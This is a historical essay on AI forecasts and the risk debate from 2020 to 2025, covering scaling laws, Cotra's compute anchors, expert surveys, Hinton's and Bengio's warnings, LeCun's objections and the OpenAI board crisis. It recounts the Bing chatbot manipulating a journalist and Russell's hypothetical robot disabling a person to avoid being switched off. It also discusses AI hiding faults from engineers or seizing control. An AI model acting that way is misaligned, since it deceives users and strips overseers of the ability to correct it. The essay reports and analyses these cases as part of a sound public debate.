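In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many language models of different sizes, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. The models' "loss", a measure of how badly they predict, fell smoothly as the researchers used more computation, more data and larger networks. When the data and network size were suited to the amount of computation, C, the loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05).

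Ten times the computation therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss took about a million times as much computation. The returns were small, but the pattern held over a very wide range and showed no sign of stopping. A laboratory could train small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a much larger one would predict text. The law did not predict which abilities a model would have at a given loss.

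OpenAI tested the pattern with GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. The model had 175 billion adjustable parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate sentences or add two-digit numbers without further training, and smaller versions were much worse at both. This gave forecasters a new kind of evidence. Moravec and Kurzweil had extrapolated the speed of computers without knowing how to turn speed into intelligence, whereas researchers could now measure how much a particular method gained from more computation.

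Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and co-written both papers, left at the end of 2020 with his sister and several colleagues, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper. They thought models would keep improving with scale and that OpenAI was not giving safety the priority it needed. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which would train large models itself to study how to make them safe.

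In this case the investment followed the results, but it came from earlier funders. Tallinn, who had funded the Singularity Institute and the Puerto Rico conference, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested.

### The safety community's estimates in 2021

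In May 2021 an employee of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, MIRI and academic centres in Oxford and Berkeley. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people, about 38%, replied. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the averages were about 30% and 40%.

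On the second question, MIRI's staff averaged 80% and OpenAI's about 21%, although both groups could read the same arguments and knew many of the same people. About a fifth of the respondents who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI. Excluding MIRI's staff and the people who gave no affiliation, the average was 28%. These figures include futures in which people survive but that are drastically worse than they might have been, so they are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

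Another survey of people working on AI risk, run at about the same time, had 75 respondents, only one of whom gave MIRI as their affiliation. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question also covered deliberate misuse, so one might have expected higher answers. But the two surveys reached different people, and this one offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Selection and wording evidently affected the averages, and people who worried less about AI had less reason to join either group.

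Some people in the community may also have understated their estimates. One researcher who discussed the results admitted to having twice given unusually low probabilities of AI arriving soon to people who might have found high ones off-putting, a mild form of preference falsification. Anyone who judged the community by its members' public statements could have thought it less concerned than it was.

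### Cotra's forecast

Open Philanthropy needed to estimate when transformative AI might arrive in order to decide how much to spend. In September 2020 its analyst Ajeya Cotra circulated a long draft report estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took her estimates from biology and called them "anchors". She assumed that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. A person is about thirty after a billion (10^9) seconds, so learning everything an adult knows might take 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations, which was her lowest anchor. Her highest, about 10^41, was an estimate of the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history.

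Between the two, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network as large as the brain. The amount depended on how long the model would have to work on a task before finding out whether it had succeeded. Training might take about 10^32 operations if the model needed only a few seconds, and about 10^37 if it needed months. She gave most of the weight to these middle estimates and left 10% for the possibility that no anchor was high enough. The lowest anchor got only 5%. GPT-3's training had already used about a third of the computation that anchor called for, and GPT-3 was plainly not about to transform society.

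Cotra then estimated when the cost would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, that chips would keep getting cheaper, and that companies would spend far more on a single model. On her best guesses, the chance of transformative AI would reach about 15% by 2036 and 50% around 2050.

Her anchors were seventeen powers of ten apart, so her result depended greatly on the weights she gave them. In December 2021 Yudkowsky criticized the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, comparing it to Moravec's forecast. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much an engineer would need, because engineers do not build minds the way evolution did. Cotra's method had an advantage over Moravec's, since she estimated how much computation it would take to train a model with a technique known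 to improve with scale. But she could not show that this technique would lead to a transformative model, and her uncertain weights could have made her date too late as easily as too early.

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cotra revised her estimate of the probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 50% by about 2040. Six years earlier, Karnofsky had given at least 10% by 2036. Cotra changed her estimate partly because language models had kept improving with scale and she had seen no major counterexample. She had also reconsidered the question, and now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start a transformation and that training it might not require the long tasks she had assumed.

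## Late 2022 to autumn 2023: ChatGPT, earlier forecasts and public warnings

On 30 November 2022, three months after Cotra brought her forecast forward, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public. Over the next year, the date by which AI researchers collectively gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI might end humanity, but LeCun disagreed.

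### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT contained little new science. It used a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers, which made it better at following instructions and holding a conversation. Bareis (2026) notes in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of the excitement about chatbots, that such models had existed for years without much public attention. Meta had released the chatbot BlenderBot in August 2022, but it got facts wrong and the company shut it down. ChatGPT got facts wrong too, but OpenAI left it running and used the public's conversations to find its faults. By February 2023 it had 100 million users.

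ChatGPT was weak evidence of anything new for people who had followed the scaling laws, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was stronger evidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, while the previous model had scored in the bottom tenth. A later reanalysis put GPT-4 nearer the 70th percentile, because OpenAI had compared it with a group that included many people who had already failed the exam. The gain over the previous model was still large.

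Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had already built a version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. In February the chatbot sent Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, messages insisting that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife for it. Microsoft had not intended this and responded by limiting the length of conversations.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter said that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It asked them to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. It also called for independent audits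 and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might replace humanity, so people with different concerns could support it, as they had the early promises of membrane technology.

No company paused because of the letter. Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail but added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered a new AI company earlier that month. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it with air strikes on data centres that broke the ban.

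### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton had worked part-time at Google since 2013. In 2015, at a meeting in London, he told Nick Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He already thought governments would use AI to terrorise people, but said he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, at 75, had resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He explained why in interviews and talks that month.

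Hinton's first reason was that the method for training artificial neural networks might be better than the brain's way of learning. For forty years he had assumed that the brain learned better, and that making networks more like brains would improve them. But GPT-4 seemed to contain far more knowledge than any one person has, and he estimated that it had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion.

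Hinton's second reason came from his recent work at Google on computers that, like brains, would use very little power. Each such machine would learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, so nobody could copy its knowledge directly into another machine. But thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each study different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy gains from what all of them learned. People share knowledge mostly through language, and he estimated that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits of information.

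Hinton then made essentially the same argument as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that more control helps with almost any goal. He added that a system that had learned from everything people have written would know how to manipulate them. He could think of few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

Bostrom had made his argument nine years earlier, so Hinton's change of mind was mostly about timing. Hinton's point about copying is an engineering fact. His comparison of connections is weaker, because a connection in a brain and a parameter in a model may do different amounts of work, and people learn to speak from far less language than GPT-4 needed. Hinton replied that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, as people do.

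Geoffrey Hinton said he had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google publicly while he worked there. He also said Google had behaved responsibly. His silence until May shows that a well-known insider can hold back an opinion for his employer's sake.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter. But he told a journalist that year that people in his field worried that fear-mongering might mislead the public and even make researchers targets for violence. He later recalled that he had known the arguments that AI could cause human extinction for years, partly through his students, and had read Russell's 2019 book about them. He had set them aside because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and that AI would bring great benefits in the meantime.

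In April 2023 he explained on his blog why he had signed the pause letter. He wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but chatbots could now pass for people in conversation, much sooner than he had expected. His main concern in that post was what people might do with the systems, including undermining democracy.

A post in May, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, set out a fuller argument. The brain is a biological machine, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could also work faster, remember more and share what it learned with other computers. Someone could therefore build a superintelligence that pursued its own goals. It would be dangerous unless those goals included humanity's well-being. They might not, either because a malicious person wanted it that way or because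 a well-meaning person failed to foresee what the system would do to complete its task.

As a remedy, Bengio proposed building AI that would model the world and answer scientists' questions without acting on its own, similar to the "tool" that Holden Karnofsky had recommended in 2012. In the summer of 2023, Bengio estimated that superhuman AI was probably five to twenty years away.

In August he wrote about why he had taken so long. The conclusion threatened the value of his life's work and set him against colleagues whose good opinion he wanted, and he thought the same feelings were stopping other researchers from looking closely at the danger. He may well be right about some of them, but this isn't an argument that the danger is real, because anyone can explain an opponent's disagreement in this way.

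Hinton and Bengio had been friends and colleagues for decades, and both based their arguments on the advantages of digital computers, so their reversals are not fully independent evidence. But both had known the basic argument for years without accepting it. They changed their views after the models' performance improved, and both cited that improvement.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

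The statement was short so that its signatories would not have to agree on anything else. It gave no probability, date or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 90%, so the signatures show that many leading researchers took the risk seriously, but not how likely they thought it was.

Politicians quickly took up the wording. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic papers on the subject, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament that September. Bengio testified twice to the US Senate in the same year. The warning was following the path van Lente had described for promises, from a claim towards an agenda for governments.

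### LeCun's case

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed neither document. He agreed that machines would one day surpass people in every domain, but he doubted that language models would get there and saw no reason why more intelligent machines would want to take over. He had made parts of this case in a 2019 *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and in a 2022 paper proposing a different design for intelligent machines. He made the rest in social media posts, interviews and a June 2023 debate in Toronto, where he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark.

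LeCun began with the limits of language models, which learn from text, whereas people and animals learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting in it. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. Companies were training their largest models on roughly a trillion words, which would take a person about 23,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, yet no model could drive as well as the teenager. In his view, language models could not really plan, had no lasting memory, and understood the physical world less well than a cat.

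He also gave a mathematical reason to expect them to fail at long tasks. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and cannot go back and change it. If each one has a probability e of introducing an error the model cannot recover from, an answer of n fragments has a probability (1 − e)^n of being correct. If e is 1%, a 100-fragment answer has about a 37% chance of being right, and a 500-fragment answer has less than a 1% chance.

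LeCun and Zador also argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species in which status helped individuals to survive and reproduce. Orangutans are almost as clever but live mostly alone and have little drive to dominate. LeCun and Zador argued that a machine would want power only if it were given that desire, which its builders would have no reason to do.

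LeCun thought engineers would make AI safe as they had made aircraft safe, by building it, watching it fail and improving it. He argued that nobody could have explained how to make a jet airliner safe in 1930, before any jet engine had flown. He proposed systems that would choose actions by how well they met a stated objective while obeying built-in limits, which he expected engineers to refine as machines progressed gradually from the intelligence of a rat to that of a human. He thought a machine could not take over the world in minutes, because progress in the physical world takes time, and that if someone did build a harmful AI, other and better AIs would help to stop it.

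LeCun instead feared that if talk of extinction led governments to regulate AI research, a few companies would end up controlling a technology through which most people would get their information. He therefore wanted companies to publish their models for anyone to use. This view suited his employer, Meta, which released its Llama 2 model this way in July 2023, but he had long favoured open research.

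In an online exchange in 2019, Russell had replied to the argument about ambition by imagining a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it can prevent this by disabling the person, then its best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling the person, even though it has no desire for power. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would leave a term protecting people out of the objective, and that engineers would correct the objective when they saw a fault.

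LeCun was right that Russell's example depends on a badly written objective, but Russell's point that a machine does not need ambition to resist being switched off also holds. Their disagreement is therefore about whether engineers will see a dangerous fault while they can still correct it. Aircraft designers can learn from a crash because it does not stop them from designing the next aircraft. The comparison with aircraft would fail if an AI system could hide a fault or prevent engineers from correcting it.

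The formula has not held up as an argument against language models in general. It assumes that no error can be corrected, but models can detect a mistake in their own text and try again, and from 2024 companies released models trained to reason at length in this way. His point about the amount of data has held up better, because models still need far more text than any person reads.

### The AI Impacts surveys

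To find out what AI researchers beyond famous figures such as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun expected, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and kept the questions almost identical. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts) reported the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the third, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) that compared all three surveys.

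| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | about 20,000 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
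| Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which covered only most jobs. Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also to judge what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

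The researchers calculated these dates from three pairs of years and probabilities given by each respondent, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and averaging them require judgement. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059 and changed it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data.

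Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3, the forecast date moved by one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in 2019, also gave 2060, although it asked about almost all economically relevant tasks rather than all tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, little more than a year apart, the date moved by thirteen years. The 2023 survey also invited researchers who had published in four additional venues, but they answered much as those from the original two did, so the change in who was invited does not explain the shift.

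The forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average date moved only one year earlier. The 2023 respondents had just lived through a year of news about ChatGPT. They may have correctly inferred from it that AI would progress more generally than they had thought, or the excitement may have affected their broad forecasts more than their specific ones. The survey results don't show which.

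Researchers did not become more fearful. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, for which the questionnaire's example was human extinction, stayed at 5%. The share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, the year of the two letters. The median probability of an extremely good outcome had already halved between 2016 and 2022. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

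They also disagreed about speed. When asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. By contrast, more than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 question was about the pace of all AI progress, so the two results are not directly comparable.

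### How the wording changed the answers

In 2023 researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Instead it was 75 years later in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Grace and her colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed. Before the question on all occupations, respondents had to consider when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing real jobs may have made them think of difficulties that they overlooked when asked about "tasks". Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although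 the question asked only when this would be possible.

Other changes in wording also affected the forecasts. Respondents who chose the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave an average forecast 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for several fixed years produced one 34 years away. AI Impacts averages the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. Even the later forecast was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so wording alone does not explain the shift. But the gap between the two forecasts shows that 2047 is not a precise date.

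Since 2022 the survey has also asked directly about extinction, and it gives each respondent one randomly chosen version of the question.

| What respondents estimated the chance of | Median (average) in 2022 | Median (average) in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
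| AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot really be higher than the first. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be due to chance, since only about 150 people had answered each version. The same gap appeared in 2023 with 1,321 and 661 answers, which makes chance less likely. AI Impacts had also suggested the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than a general statement that includes it.

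The effect was much larger in another study that Grace and her colleagues cite. College graduates who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates of AI extinction risk almost a million times lower than graduates who did not. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, doubts that AI researchers would react this way. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not.

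Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while a panel of AI experts put it at 3%. These estimates are for extinction only, whereas the AI Impacts questions also include permanent disempowerment.

### Who refused to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, was among the 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions, and told *Scientific American*, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to these could be made to look alarming. He wanted funding for a careful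 analysis of each risk instead of a poll that didn't require respondents to justify their numbers.

Dietterich's objection is strongest against the question about good and bad outcomes, which does assume that such machines will exist. The questions about extinction do not assume this, and two of the three had the same median of 5%. He was also right that respondents did not have to explain their estimates.

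Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the survey did not explain how AI was supposed to cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she does not do extra work for strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those eager to be heard, and noted that it left out AI ethics conferences. Some researchers also distrusted AI Impacts because it had received money from effective altruist funders.

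Grace replied to *Scientific American* that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She answered the other criticisms in 2025, writing that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people could have quit in protest. On funding, she pointed out that AI Impacts had paid about 2,000 respondents $50 each to reduce bias, and argued that it would make little sense to spend that money and then slant the results.

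Her strongest evidence was that the median extinction estimate was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore cannot have produced that figure.

Suppose that a tenth of the 85% who did not take part, about 1,700 people, stayed away because they thought the risk was zero, and that the rest resembled those who answered. The median for everyone invited would then be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the actual respondents, which by Grace's calculation is still 5%. The figure is therefore fairly robust, unless far more people refused for Dietterich's reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns of a different selection effect, that surveys like this may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what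 the field can achieve.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the results were "coming soon", and AI Impacts' blog has no post announcing them.

### Promise and apocalypse together

Bareis studied how ChatGPT became a sensation, not whether researchers' forecasts were right. The study covered the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of seventeen prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from late 2022 to August 2024. Bareis describes four elements that made up the hype.

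First, companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the model was trained to produce likely sequences of words and could not look anything up. Second, the chatbots' uncanny behaviour, such as Bing's messages to Roose, fascinated journalists and users. Third, the press reported the rivalry between Microsoft and Google as a battle. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he was sometimes concerned when people talked of a race.

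The fourth element combined promises of salvation with warnings of doom. In February 2023 Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history, and both hopeful and scary. The two open letters followed within months. Bareis argues that they drew attention to a speculative catastrophe and away from present problems such as misinformation and the power of a few companies. The executives responsible for the systems warned about them, but none stopped building them.

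This matches Brown's observation that hope and fear about a technology reinforce each other. But Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the start, so calling the warnings hype assumes they are implausible. Bareis supports that assumption by arguing that language models do not understand what they write, which Hinton would dispute. The study also cannot measure how much the warnings added to the excitement. ChatGPT had 100 million users before either letter appeared, so fear of extinction did not cause its initial success. The pause letter also mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and the need for audits, even if journalists concentrated on the threat to civilisation.

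### Warnings as marketing

Days after the pause letter, Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, wrote that the companies selling AI wanted people to be afraid of it, because a business that believes a product could change or destroy the world will want to buy it before its competitors do. The same week, four critics of large language models, including Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender, argued that the letter added to the hype and distracted from harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

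A third version of the objection was that large companies were using the warnings to obtain regulation that favoured them. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most powerful models. Licences tend to protect established companies, because newcomers find it harder to meet the requirements. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, said that large companies were promoting the idea that AI could cause human extinction to obtain rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. LeCun made a similar accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

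The objection is most plausible for executives, who sold the product, called it dangerous and kept developing it. But Altman had voiced the fear in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it to sell ChatGPT. Executives can also sincerely hold beliefs that help their business.

It is much less plausible for the scientists. Hinton gave up his position at Google. Bengio had no chatbot to sell, and he risked his standing among colleagues who thought such fears unscientific. Both warned the public that the research that had made them famous might end in disaster.

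The reply has limits. Hinton was 75, had made a fortune by selling a company to Google, and said he had also wanted to retire. His warnings made him better known than ever, so his sacrifice was real but not ruinous. And even a warning that requires a sacrifice shows only that the person giving it is sincere, not that the forecast is correct.

The same dispute was still going on in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the fear of AI killing everyone was "not a marketing stunt". According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to sound sensible. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect them to exaggerate instead.

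## Late 2023 to 2025: optimists, sceptics and the alarmed draw apart

Technologists remained divided after the public warnings of 2023. Some investors and engineers argued that slowing AI down was the real danger, while several of OpenAI's most worried employees resigned. Most academic researchers who answered surveys did not expect current methods to produce human-level AI, and extinction was not their main worry. Two well-known forecasters pushed their predicted dates back by about three years during 2025, then brought them forward by about a year and a half in early 2026.

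### Accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began on Twitter in 2022, partly as a joke at the expense of effective altruism. Its best-known advocate used the name Beff Jezos. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran the chip company Extropic. He argued that living things and economies spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, and that people should go along with this tendency by building as much intelligence as they can. The movement's early supporters wrote that they had no special loyalty to biological life, much as Hans Moravec had done in the 1980s. The argument is weak because a tendency to spread by using energy, which forest fires also have, doesn't show that people should encourage it.

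The movement gained a rich ally in Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. On 16 October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos, Ray Kurzweil and the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land. Andreessen defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He claimed that a sixty-year campaign had demoralised society under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He also wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder".

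If AI will cure diseases, delaying it means that some people die who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on the risk being very small, or on delay doing nothing to reduce it. He argued for neither, because he had dismissed the idea of extinction risk from the start.

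He also claimed that comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains by doing what they are relatively best at, guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. The principle shows that people would still have something to trade, but not that they could live on what they earned.

Andreessen denied that his outlook was political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto lacks caveats, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict of a committed investor. Other technologists looked for a middle position. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and computer security, ahead of those that help attackers.

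### The crisis at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors voted for the dismissal. One of them, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back in charge within five days, and Sutskever, Toner and a third director lost their seats.

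The evidence is mixed for the view, held by many commentators, that the crisis was a battle between people who feared AI and people who wanted to speed it up. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But a law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the directors thought OpenAI's models were.

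The employees' letter is also a poor guide to what they believed. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal endangered that deal. They signed by name and could watch the number of signatures grow, so an employee with doubts about him had good reasons to keep quiet. These are the usual conditions for an information cascade and for preference falsification, though many employees no doubt sincerely wanted him back.

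The affair did change what people could expect of OpenAI's structure. Its founders had given control to a non-profit board so that people without a financial stake could stop the company if necessary. The first time the board tried to use that power against the chief executive, employees and investors forced it to back down.

### Resignations and the "right to warn"

In July 2023 OpenAI had formed a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

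Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, had left OpenAI in April because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Journalists revealed these agreements in May, and OpenAI stopped enforcing them. Kokotajlo's refusal, like Hinton's resignation, is good evidence of sincerity. The agreements help explain why the public had heard so little from people who left earlier.

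On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and that no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them, including human extinction. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to punish those who went public when other channels had failed. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo, who signed it, told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

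Such resignations can change a company's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August that about fourteen of roughly thirty people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had left. If, for illustration, those fourteen had put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the sixteen who stayed had put it at 10%, the group's average would have fallen from 24% to 10%. Anthropic's average would have risen as it hired some of them, and someone comparing the two companies might have concluded that their staff had seen different evidence.

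### Amodei's hopes and the change of tone in Paris

In October 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. A year later he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could go right. He thought AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026, and predicted that it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That might mean preventing nearly all infectious disease, curing most cancers and doubling the human lifespan.

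A tenfold speed-up is large, but far smaller than the explosion I. J. Good had imagined. Amodei explained that research needs more than intelligence. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run, and some data have yet to be collected. He said he had talked mostly about danger until then because market forces would probably deliver the benefits anyway, so his effort mattered more where the outcome was in doubt. He also did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own product.

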